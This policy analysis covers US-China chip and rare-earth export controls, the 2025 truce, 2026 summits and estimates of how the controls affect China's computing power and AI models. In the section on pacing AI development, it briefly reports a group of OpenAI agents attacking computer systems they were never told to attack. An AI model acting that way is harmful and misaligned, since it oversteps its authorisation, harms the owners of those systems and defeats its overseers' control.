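China publishes its lists of controlled items and selected criminal convictions. But it has not released, for example, a rule explaining the limits on H200 imports or regular figures on how many mineral licences it delays or refuses. Most of what outsiders know comes from foreign companies and trade associations, and a company waiting for a licence has good reason to keep quiet. American enforcement failures are therefore better documented, but not necessarily more common.

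### Obeying both governments

Suppose a Singapore toolmaker uses American components and Chinese magnets, and a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List orders a spare part subject to American rules. If the toolmaker delivers without a licence, BIS can fine it or cut off its American components. If it refuses and cites American law, the customer might sue under the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, and MOFCOM could put the toolmaker on the Unreliable Entity List or delay its next shipment of magnets.

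Applying for an American licence may not help if China's Ministry of Commerce won't let the US Bureau of Industry and Security inspect the Chinese factory. The H200 rules could create a similar conflict, because American exporters must report certain remote users while Chinese law restricts what information companies may give foreign authorities.

Large companies can reduce the risk by giving their Chinese operations separate suppliers, staff and computer systems. This costs money and can weaken head office's control, as Nexperia found. Smaller companies more often turn down a doubtful order and give a commercial reason, such as a lack of capacity. Neither government has a record of these lost sales, including some that both would have allowed.

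## How have the two sides' moves shaped each other?

The clearest exchange between the two governments began on 29 September 2025, when BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. Ten days later, China announced controls on foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths. Both governments suspended their measures that November, and both suspensions now last until 10 January 2027. Other moves are harder to identify as replies because each government also has domestic reasons to restrict technology.

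### Weaponised interdependence

Some countries can turn trade against their rivals much more easily than others. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) attribute this to the shape of global networks. Payments, data and goods tend to pass through a few hubs, and a government with legal authority over a hub can collect information about what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

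The government also needs suitable laws and agencies. Farrell and Newman found that the United States and its allies could use SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, both to gather information and to shut countries out. Washington could also gather information through the internet, but it had no institutions for making American companies shut other countries out.

Chips and minerals fit the theory fairly well. Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that a chokepoint requires a near-monopoly, and gives Nvidia's AI chips and China's rare-earth refining as examples. BIS and MOFCOM are the institutions that let the two governments use these chokepoints. Their licensing systems also have a panopticon effect, since applicants must disclose their customers and how the goods will be used.

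Farrell and Newman predicted that targeted states would respond, perhaps by withdrawing from the network, turning it against their stronger rival, or rebuilding it so that others become more vulnerable. If they are right, China is likely to both retaliate and reduce its exposure. It is likely to find this easier if its government can override the companies that profit from the existing network.

The prediction is broad enough to fit almost any hostile or protective Chinese measure, and Farrell and Newman say their theory does not precisely predict a rival's strategy. Timing, official statements and close similarities between the rules can help show whether one move caused another.

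### The ownership rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's stated purpose in *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* was to stop diversion. The rule adds together listed companies' stakes in the same business. If one listed company owns 30 percent of a supplier and another owns 25 percent, their combined 55 percent triggers the restrictions. If the second company cuts its stake to 15 percent, the total falls to 45 percent and the restrictions no longer apply.

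Restrictions also pass down a chain of companies. For example, a listed company might own 60 percent of a subsidiary that owns half of a third company. The rule would cover the third company, even though the listed company's indirect share of it is only 30 percent.

The rule affected about 20,000 Chinese companies, according to Caixin's *Export Rule That Roped in 20,000 Chinese Firms* (2025). Most were not named on any American list, so exporters had to trace their customers' shareholders.

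The rule covered the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia because its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been on the Entity List since December 2024. Dutch court records showed that American officials had warned the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to gain an exemption. Trivium China (2025) reported that Beijing cited the records as proof that the rule had harmed Chinese companies abroad. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under American pressure.

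### China's response in October 2025

The exchange took less than two months:

- **Mid-September 2025:** American and Chinese officials hold trade talks in Madrid.
- **29 September:** BIS issues the ownership rule, with immediate effect.
- **9 October:** China announces its rare-earth package.
- **10 October:** President Trump threatens an extra 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on critical software.
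- **30 October:** Trump and Xi Jinping meet in Busan, South Korea, and agree on a truce.
- **7 to 10 November:** MOFCOM and then BIS suspend their rules.

MOFCOM explained its controls in two ways in the same set of answers to journalists. It called them a normal refinement of China's export-control system, prompted by the military uses of rare earths. It also complained that in the 20 days after the Madrid talks the United States had introduced the ownership rule, put more Chinese organisations on its lists and gone ahead with port fees on Chinese ships.

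Both accounts may be partly true. Ten days is little time to write several detailed announcements, so Chinese officials had probably prepared much of the package before BIS acted. The ownership rule could still explain the package's timing and why it treated companies half-owned by listed ones in the same way.

U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer called China's package economic coercion, "not proportional retaliation," in a statement that Henry Farrell quoted in October 2025. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China's Long Economic War*, calls it "calibrated retaliation" that left room for negotiation.

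Greer's description fits the package's scope, which went well beyond trade with the United States, and Liu's fits its schedule. Most of the controls were due to start on 8 November or later, after the leaders' meeting, so China could offer to suspend them before they caused much damage.

### The Busan truce

Most concessions in the truce were reciprocal, according to MOFCOM. The United States suspended the ownership rule for a year, and China suspended its October controls for the same period. Each side also suspended port fees on the other's ships. The United States removed a 10 percent tariff linked to fentanyl and kept a further 24 percent tariff on hold.

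The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) says that China made a much larger concession, agreeing to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. MOFCOM's narrower version has proved more accurate, because China still enforces the licence requirement it introduced in April 2025.

Chinese officials can keep control over a sale even when they suspend a measure. In April 2025 MOFCOM banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American organisations. The ban is now suspended, but exporters must still apply for a licence to supply them, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026) reports that Chinese companies also need approval to deal with 11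 American organisations on the Unreliable Entity List, even though the measures against them are suspended. China extended both suspensions for two months from 10 November 2026.

The ownership rule is not in force as of early December 2026. When BIS first suspended it, MOFCOM said the two governments would keep discussing what should happen after the one-year suspension, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. pause on 50-percent ownership rule is important step* (2025). So far they have agreed only to extend the suspension by two months.

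BIS has not withdrawn the rule and says it will consider public comments on it in later rulemaking. Unless BIS extends the suspension again, the rule will automatically return after 10 January 2027. Exporters therefore still have a reason to keep records of who owns their customers.

### The three summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before the end of November. The main results that either side has made public are modest:

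| Meeting | Result |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A framework for a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", followed by a joint Board of Trade |
| Washington, September | An extension of the truce to 10 January 2027 |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | An understanding that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary |

The earlier meetings also produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods and a promise to communicate better about the risks of AI, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November. Its tariff plan covers "non-strategic" imports, mostly farm products and consumer goods, so it does little for companies that trade in chips.

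After returning from Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026, republished from Reuters). This understanding goes further than a November 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

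How much further is unclear. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made with AI, then spoke only of "major" operations. The first wording could cover a drone choosing a target, but the second might not. Bessent mentioned other safeguards but did not explain them or say how either country could check the other's compliance.

The understanding also leaves export controls unchanged. Bessent said in the same interview that American AI companies had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models, and that the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under licence.

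In Shenzhen, the American side wanted China to buy more farm goods, ease its rare-earth controls and release two detained Americans. China's official account did not mention these subjects, the truce or chip controls, according to *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne. Rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025.

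Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat quoted in the same report, says Beijing has learned to keep its promises "step by step". This approach leaves China something to withhold if Washington becomes more hostile. It also gives American officials reason to doubt that China will keep all its promises.

The next chance to extend the truce is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But Scott Kennedy of the think tank CSIS says the leaders might negotiate right up to the January deadline (quoted in Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Kennedy adds that the dispute's focus has moved from tariffs to export controls.

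### China's answer to the November chip rule

BIS filed its rule on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, and the rule took effect three days later, the day the leaders met in Shenzhen. China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM threatened countermeasures if the United States insisted "on going its own way", as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports.

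Both ministries said the rule went against what the two leaders had agreed, but the published terms of the truce do not clearly support this. The terms list specific measures for each side to suspend, and MOFCOM's summary includes no general promise to avoid new export controls. Trivium China had concluded before the Busan meeting that Beijing wanted a pause on all hostile measures during the talks. If Xi obtained such a promise in private, neither government has published it.

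A week after threatening countermeasures, MOFCOM extended the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. A researcher at an institute under the ministry told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". China may have decided the chip rule was not worth ending the truce over, or it may be saving its response for the January negotiations. The mineral suspension will outlast the truce by 17 days, so Beijing could let the truce end first and reimpose the ban later.

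### Copying the American system

The October 2025 package is also the strongest evidence that China has borrowed from American export law. It contained Chinese versions of three American rules, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). It was MOFCOM's first use of its legal power to control trade between two foreign countries, according to White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls*.

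MOFCOM came close to acknowledging the American model when it defended the package. It said that American rules sometimes set the limit on controlled content at zero, and that the American control list has more than 3,000 items while China's has about 900. The item counts are a poor comparison, because one broad entry can cover more trade than many narrow ones. The point about the zero limit is stronger, because it shows that Washington had already claimed control over foreign products with very little American content.

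Farrell argues that China was "very deliberately copying the US", including in the information it demands from companies. In 2021 the Biden administration asked chipmakers such as TSMC to share data on their inventories and customers, and warned that it could compel them if they refused. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) now collects similar details through rare-earth licences.

Farrell also sees a change in China's methods, from unexplained delays and informal pressure, as when Japan lost access to rare earths in 2010, to formal rules. Formal rules make it clearer to companies what Beijing wants, and they create a staff and procedures that outlast a single dispute. Farrell thought China was unlikely to withdraw the October rules. China suspended most of them within a month, but the system behind them remains, as he also expected.

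Chinese researchers have continued to study the American approach since the truce. The March 2026 proposal for 63 controlled technologies, published in the *Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences*, draws on American advisory committees, public consultation and technology reviews, according to *China team drafts ‘comprehensive’ sanctions list targeting US, allies*, a South China Morning Post report republished by The Star. The researchers noted that Washington restricts emerging technologies in which a rival is catching up, as well as those with obvious military uses.

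The team found candidates by combining existing technology lists with patent searches. For advanced materials alone, it sorted more than 215,000 international patent records by computer to identify important groups of inventions. Specialists from research, industry and government-linked bodies then reviewed the results. The final list includes satellite-based quantum encryption, space robotics, perovskite solar cells, electromagnetic catapults and small AI computers that work away from a data centre.

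Patents are a convenient way to see where China is strong, but they don't reliably show what it can still protect. Patented inventions are already public, so an export restriction would mainly protect the unpublished skills needed to manufacture them well. The number of patents can also reflect government incentives to file them.

The proposal is better evidence of imitation than of retaliation. It offers a general method for choosing technologies, and its first author, Xianke Peng, described it as "only an academic-level exploration". When MOFCOM proposed adding 40 technologies to its catalogue in October 2026, it did not say it had used the researchers' list.

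### Has China's hold over minerals restrained Washington?

Deterrence is hard to prove because it leaves no new rule to examine. The best direct evidence is a December 2025 Financial Times report that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over a hacking campaign. American officials told the newspaper that the administration would also avoid major new export controls, so as not to upset the truce.

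China's leverage also helped undo some earlier American restrictions. In July 2025, soon after magnet shortages had stopped some factories, the United States removed its new restrictions on chip-design software and allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 decision was part of the deal on magnets. Such reversals are easier to observe than cases in which China's leverage kept officials from proposing a restriction at all.

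The Trump administration had other reasons for restraint besides minerals. Trump wanted China to buy American soybeans, and Nvidia was lobbying to sell the H20. Without records of the administration's discussions, it is impossible to say how much each reason mattered.

Any restraint Washington was showing had limits by November 2026. It issued the chip rule even though China still dominated the refining of heavy rare earths, the truce had eight weeks left and the leaders were about to meet. Four days after the summit, it added Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company, to the Entity List, but it kept the ownership rule suspended throughout. China's leverage seems to have been more effective at protecting a concession it had already negotiated than at preventing new restrictions, though this is based on only one month of events.

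### Domestic aims

The main rival explanation is that each government mostly follows its own plans. This explanation is strongest for China's attempt to reduce its dependence on foreign chips. China created the Big Fund, its main state investor in chips, in 2014, and its Made in China 2025 plan set targets for domestic components in 2015. Both came before the American decision to cut off the telecoms company ZTE in 2018, which Farrell and Newman suggest made Beijing reconsider its reliance on foreign suppliers.

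American pressure could still have changed the speed and cost of the policy. Chinese internet companies had little reason to choose unproven domestic chips while they could buy Nvidia's freely, and the controls gave them a reason. Beijing's limits on H200 imports also fit Farrell and Newman's expectation that a government can leave a network more easily if it can overrule companies that want to stay. Bessent similarly said H200 orders were low because China was trying to build its own range of chips.

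The United States has been trying to reduce its dependence on Chinese minerals too. The Defense Department guaranteed prices for the rare-earth producer MP Materials three months after China introduced its April 2025 licences. But the department had supported the company since 2020, so here too a foreign threat added urgency to an existing policy. The Economist's *Xi Jinping’s weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* argues that China weakens its hold over rare earths each time it exploits it, because customers look for alternatives, though replacing Chinese refineries could take years.

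Domestic politics probably explains the timing of the November 2026 chip rule better than anything Beijing did. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule came amid attention to chip smuggling and predictions of intense congressional scrutiny. The Republicans had just lost the midterm elections.

The rule's content responded more to Chinese companies than to the Chinese government, since BIS aimed it at the companies' use of data centres in third countries. The 2023 chip thresholds were likewise a response to products such as Nvidia's A800. Both sets of rules could have become stricter even if Beijing had never retaliated.

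Domestic aims are a weaker explanation for Washington's decision to suspend the ownership rule. BIS introduced the rule because listed companies could buy through their subsidiaries, and they still can. Washington has accepted that gap in its controls since November 2025 in return for China suspending its October rules.

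## What have the controls done to computing power and AI progress?

American controls have almost certainly reduced the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. The controls' effect on Chinese models is less clear, because those models are still only months behind American ones. Americans disagree about whether to tighten the controls, largely because they expect different things from AI over the next few years.

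### The case for tighter controls

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) calls compute the most important ingredient in AI development. A company with more chips can train larger models, serve more customers and run more of the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Anthropic says Chinese developers have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but that a lack of chips holds them back. Chhabra (2025), who leads Anthropic's national security policy, told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute".

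The argument is stronger if AI can do the research that improves AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. A developer with six times as many chips could run six times as many automated researchers, and their discoveries would make the next generation of researchers better. An early lead in chips could therefore become a lasting lead in models. Rhodium Group says that AI cannot yet build its successors without human help, but may be close to doing so.

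Anthropic believes that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping chip smuggling, restricting overseas data centres and preventing distillation. It wants democracies to use that time to set rules for AI and strengthen their defences. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing could have used it to find and exploit flaws in American infrastructure.

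Many people outside AI companies also support this position. Feith (2026), who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, told the Senate in June that export controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the controls. It competes with Chinese developers, and because it does not sell Claude in China, the controls cost it much less than they cost Nvidia.

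### Slowing down without losing the lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also defends the controls as a way to make AI development safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that developers should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack.

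Slowing AI development to work on safety is risky if a rival keeps going. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety and still be ahead. With a seven-month lead, the same delay would leave it only one month ahead. By this reasoning, controls that slow China give American developers more time for safety work.

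Some of the delays Amodei now proposes are long enough for this to matter. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one. If a company released two such models a year and each wait stopped all its progress for 75 days, it would lose about five months a year. The real loss would be smaller because other research could continue. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed its next large training run by at least six weeks.

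Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that the United States should coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Doing both is hard because, although the controls might give Beijing a reason to negotiate, they also make Washington appear to want a slower pace mainly for China. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) also questions Anthropic's motives, noting that the company called for a slowdown days after reportedly filing to go public.

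Some critics doubt that China has to be slowed before the United States regulates its own AI developers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that starting with domestic regulation may be good. Anthropic's own account gives that view some support. If Chinese developers stay close partly by distilling American models, slower American progress would leave them with weaker models to copy. But they could still catch up, and a Chinese company that did would no longer need to copy American models.

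Lawfare points to Beijing's refusal to let its companies buy H200s freely. A country whose top priority was to build the most capable AI as fast as possible would have let them buy the better chip. The refusal is good evidence of China's priorities so far, but those priorities could change quickly if an American model gave its owner a clear military advantage.

The Center for American Progress recommends discussing the pace of AI development directly with China, despite the lack of trust. Washington could do this without dropping its controls. A deal would need ways to check compliance, but the two governments have not announced any.

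### The case for selling chips

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 and was back in the job by 1 December, when he gave Congress a written statement opposing tighter controls. But he accepts that "national security must set the boundaries", according to *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Huang told Fox Business that sales abroad bring in revenue, taxes and jobs (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*). He also argues that these sales spread American technology, so that developers around the world build their software on it, and that if American companies leave China, their customers will pay for the growth of Chinese competitors. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports his warning that restrictions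 could give Huawei a protected market.

Those who share this view usually expect AI to develop gradually. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* states this condition in its title. If no model is about to become powerful enough to decide the competition, a lead of several months matters less, while lost customers and stronger rivals could hurt American companies for years. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes China as the American technology industry's best customer and its biggest threat. Sales to China can help fund American companies' next products, but too many could strengthen China's military.

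Critics also question what the United States gains from its lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a small advantage in models would become military dominance when factories, energy and alliances also matter. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly says that supporters of the controls left the advantages of reaching human-level AI first "unspecified". Mythos is a partial answer, since finding software flaws before an adversary does has obvious military value, but it does not show that the advantage would last.

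### The Chinese view

Chinese officials call the controls an abuse of national security that disrupts normal trade, and say China will develop its own technology regardless. Chinese analysts are more willing to admit that the controls hurt. Those quoted by Tao in the state newspaper Global Times said tighter rules could limit access to advanced computing. One of them, Ma Jihua, expected companies that had planned to run models on H200s to change their plans, and thought a long halt in shipments could speed up the switch to Chinese chips.

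Another of the analysts, Xiang Ligang, argued that China could match or beat the United States at making useful AI cheap and widely available, even if its best models stayed behind. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, similarly testified to a House committee that Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about efficient models, adoption and robots than about reaching human-level AI first. He attributed this partly to Beijing's preferences and partly to shortages of chips and capital.

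If Chan is right, the gap between the best American and Chinese models only partly measures what the controls have achieved. A Chinese factory may gain more from a cheap model that inspects parts reliably than from one that proves theorems. The controls could still slow the adoption of such models, because companies need chips to run AI for millions of users as well as to train it.

### Rhodium's scenarios

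Rhodium Group's December 2026 note compares computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power available to Chinese companies, including what they rent abroad, and considers two American policies.

Under **managed access**, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under **strict enforcement**, Washington restricts remote access, stops chip smuggling and withdraws H200 licences. Both scenarios assume that Washington closes the unregulated routes. Rhodium also varies its assumption about how quickly Chinese factories increase their output. The table shows how many times as much computing power the United States would have as China.

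| Policy | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese output | 2030, strong Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

In 2027, strict enforcement would double the gap in computing power from 6 to 12 times, equivalent to halving China's computing power. Other estimates suggest this is plausible. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates that rented American chips could add more than 60 percent to China's own supply. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's total through 2025.

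Suppose China owns 100 units of computing power, 33 of them smuggled, and rents another 60. Ending the rentals would cut its total from 160 to 100 and make the gap 1.6 times as large. Removing the smuggled chips as well would leave 67 units and make the gap 2.4 times as large. Rhodium's doubling is between the two. Enforcement cannot easily remove chips that are already in China, so the lower end of this range is more realistic at first.

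By 2030, the gap between the United States and China depends as much on the output of China's own factories as on American policy. Strict enforcement produces the largest gap if Chinese output is weak, but only a fivefold gap if output is strong, which is the same gap that managed access produces if output is weak.

This overlap allows a test of Huang's argument. On Rhodium's figures, China would have 20 percent as much computing power as the United States under managed access, or 33 percent with a Chinese production boom. Under strict enforcement, it would have 6 percent, or 20 percent with a boom. In the case most favourable to Huang, strict enforcement causes a boom that managed access would have prevented, and China has 20 percent under both policies. Tighter controls would therefore not increase China's relative computing power by 2030 on these figures, though they might fail to reduce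 it.

There is still a case for selling chips. In the example, American companies would have given up years of revenue for nothing. China's computing power would also come from its own factories, which Washington could not shut off, whereas a cloud company can end a rental at any time. A successful Chinese industry could also keep growing after 2030 and sell chips to other countries. Huang's argument is therefore stronger over ten or fifteen years than over four.

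Rhodium thinks neither scenario is likely in its pure form. It expects fear of Chinese retaliation and changing influence in the White House to produce an inconsistent mix of the two, while Beijing continues to replace American chips. That outcome could be worse than either policy, because the United States would lose some sales without securing the largest possible lead.

### Why other estimates differ

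Published estimates of the gap range from a 31-fold American lead to a slight Chinese lead, mainly because they measure different things. IFP estimated in an earlier analysis that the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 if Washington banned all chip exports and nobody smuggled any. Selling China the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, would cut that ratio to less than 4. If other American chipmakers also sold comparable chips, China could acquire 1.1 times as much as the United States in the most extreme case.

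IFP counts chips added in a single year, while Rhodium counts everything installed. Suppose the United States has 100 units and adds 100, while China has 15 and adds 5. The United States then leads by 20 to 1 in new computing power but by 10 to 1 in total computing power (200 units to 20). Annual figures respond faster to a change in policy, but totals are a better guide to what developers can use.

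Estimates of Chinese production also differ widely. In its analysis of the January 2026 rule, IFP said that a million H200-class chips would provide about four times the computing power China could manufacture that year. That implies Chinese output equal to about 250,000 H100s, while Epoch AI estimates about 880,000 for Huawei alone. IFP may have excluded chips that depend on foreign memory, but that would not explain the whole difference. Such a large difference makes any forecast for 2030 uncertain.

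National totals can hide how much a shipment would help one company. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek as much computing power as xAI's Colossus 2, one of the largest American data centres, had in March 2026. It estimates that even 100,000 could let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million users a month, though this number is theoretical because it depends on how much users ask and how long the answers are. However, very few H200s reached mainland China.

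### What Chinese developers say about chips

Chinese developers have complained for years about their limited access to chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been a problem for the company, but the ban on advanced chips was. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American companies could devote huge amounts of computing power to research while his team used most of its chips to serve customers. He estimated at most a 20 percent chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American developers within three to five years.

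DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on its V3.2 model says that the model knows less about the world than leading closed models because DeepSeek used less computing power to train it. This is better evidence than a general complaint because it links the shortage of computing power to a particular weakness.

Executives may exaggerate the shortage, because it gives them an excuse for falling behind and strengthens their case when they ask Beijing for permission to import chips. Anthropic quotes one cloud executive as calling the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge", but that executive would presumably have been one of the buyers.

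Prices support the developers' account. By late October 2026, an H200 server cost nearly three times as much in mainland China as in the United States, although Huang had said in May that China had all the chips it needed. Buyers would not pay that much if Chinese chips were an adequate substitute for every use. But high prices do not show how much of the shortage US controls caused, because Beijing was also blocking imports.

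### How far behind are Chinese models?

Researchers can measure China's lag by finding when an American model first matched a Chinese model's score. In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to fourteen. Anthropic's estimate in May was "at least several months". Goujon and colleagues rate China more favourably, but their rating also reflects adoption.

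The gap between Chinese and American models does not seem to have grown much under the controls. In an essay reposted as *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls*, Amodei wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models that were seven to ten months old. But Chinese companies could still smuggle chips or rent them abroad throughout this period. A CNBC report cited by Tao in late November 2026 said that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could widen the gap through 2027.

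The same lag in months also matters more when progress speeds up. If American developers improve their models twice as fast, a seven-month lag represents twice as much progress. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026. If so, Chinese developers have to speed up just to stay seven months behind.

Public tests don't cover models that companies haven't released publicly. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, so a ranking of publicly available models would have understated the American lead then. Chinese companies may also hold back strong models, and Anthropic says they increasingly keep their best ones closed.

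A rough calculation shows why the computing gap and the model gap can look so different. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. If it grows fourfold and developers in both countries use their chips equally well, then:

lag in months ≈ 12 × ln(computing gap) ÷ ln 4

A sixfold gap in computing power would put China about 15 months behind, roughly twice the average measured lag. Chinese developers must make up the difference through means such as more efficient training, copying published methods, distillation and concentrating their chips on a few important projects. The comparison is crude, because a country's total computing power is a poor guide to the size of its largest training run.

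By the same formula, each doubling of the gap adds six months to China's lag. In 2030, strict enforcement would make that lag four to eleven months longer than it would be under managed access, depending on Chinese output. The extra months could be decisive for someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly, but may not justify the lost sales for someone who expects gradual progress.

### Lost sales and research spending

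The best-known study of American suppliers is *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. It matched Chinese companies targeted by export controls with their American suppliers. The suppliers' share prices fell by about 2.5 percent more than expected around the time the controls were announced. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of $130 billion.

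The affected suppliers also became less profitable, employed fewer people and borrowed less from banks. They were more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those not on any list. The study found no sign that they replaced these customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries.

These results show that export controls can cost American companies a lot, but the data cover many industries and mostly predate the AI chip boom. A fall in a company's share price also reflects the losses investors expect, and they can be wrong, particularly if demand for a product later rises as sharply as it did for Nvidia's chips.

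Other studies simulate losses that have not happened. In 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours support for the technology industry, estimated that if American chip companies lost all their sales to China, they would lose $77 billion in the first year and cut research spending by about $14 billion, or 24 percent. This is a reasonable warning about complete separation but a poor estimate of the effect of the existing controls, which do not restrict many ordinary chips.

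Nvidia's results illustrate why lost sales need not reduce research. When Washington halted H20 exports in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. It also said it had lost $2.5 billion of sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion the next. Yet its research spending had risen from $8.7 billion to $12.9 billion in the previous financial year, when earlier controls were already in force. *Nvidia rules out Huang's return, forms export compliance panel* (Tao and Chi, 2026) reports that the company's quarterly revenue was up 103 percent in November 2026, even though it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

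When factories cannmake enough AI chips to meet demand, Nvidia can sell American customers much of what it would have sold to Chinese ones, so the controls cost it little revenue. They would cost it more if the boom ended and Nvidia had chips it could not sell. Toolmakers are already more vulnerable, because they depend more on China and few other customers need so many machines for making older chips.

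### Have the controls helped Chinese chipmakers?

Nvidia has lost most of its market share in China. Huang told the Associated Press that the company had about 95 percent of the market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The Chinese technology site Kuai Keji reports that Nvidia's share fell from 55 percent in 2025 to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from 20.3 to 28 percent (*出口管制埋下伏笔！黄仁勋离职前英伟达已遭遇国产芯片冲击*, 2026).

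The site does not give a source for these figures, so they are best read as approximate. By these figures, Huawei gained less than 8 of the 21 percentage points that Nvidia lost, and other suppliers gained the rest. Kuai Keji attributes the change mainly to unreliable access to Nvidia's products, which has led customers to choose chips they can be sure of getting.

Chinese chipmakers' market share is weak evidence that the controls have made China better at producing chips, because it rises whenever Nvidia sells less. Huawei's total output is better evidence. It is rising quickly, but American controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit it.

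The controls may have helped Chinese companies invent more without making them more productive. *Mapping U.S.-China Technology Decoupling* (2024), by Pengfei Han, Wei Jiang and Danqing Mei, used patent data to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated. In fields where they had separated more, Chinese companies produced more patents but had lower productivity and market values. This is a correlation across many technologies and doesn't isolate the effect of the chip controls, but it suggests that self-reliance can hurt the companies that have to achieve it.

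Supporters of sales also argue that Chinese buyers of Nvidia chips continue to depend on American technology. That may have been true before Beijing restricted imports. If Washington relaxes its controls while Beijing keeps its own, Chinese developers may use American chips for the hardest work and move everything else to Huawei chips.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. The gap between the two countries' models reflects that unknown starting point as well as the effect of the controls:

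observed lag = lag without controls + effect of controls

The observed lag between Chinese and American models is not enough to determine the effect of the controls. Suppose the lag is seven months. If Chinese models would have been level with American ones without the controls, the controls account for all seven months. If Chinese models would have been ten months behind, the controls have reduced the lag by three months, perhaps by forcing Chinese developers to become more efficient.

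A small gap therefore does not prove that the controls have failed. Brookings doubts their effectiveness because DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable open-source models while they were in force. This success shows that the controls did not stop Chinese AI, but the companies might have built even better models with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips. They also had chips they had bought before the rules tightened or rented in other countries.

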